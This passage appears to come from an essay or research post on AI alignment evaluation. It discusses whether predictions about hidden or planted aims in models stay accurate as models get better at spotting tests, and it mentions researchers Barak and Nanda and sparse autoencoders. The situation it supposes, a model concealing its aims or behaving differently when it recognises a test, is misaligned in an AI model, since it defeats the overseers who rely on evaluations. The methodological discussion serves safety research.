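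If the predictions stayed accurate as models improved, that would support Barak's view. If they became less accurate as models got better at spotting tests, that would suggest researchers had agreed on the part of the problem that was easiest to see. Neither result would be conclusive, because a planted aim may be easier or harder to find than one that arises accidentally. Researchers would have to say beforehand which result would change their minds, as Nanda did with sparse autoencoders.
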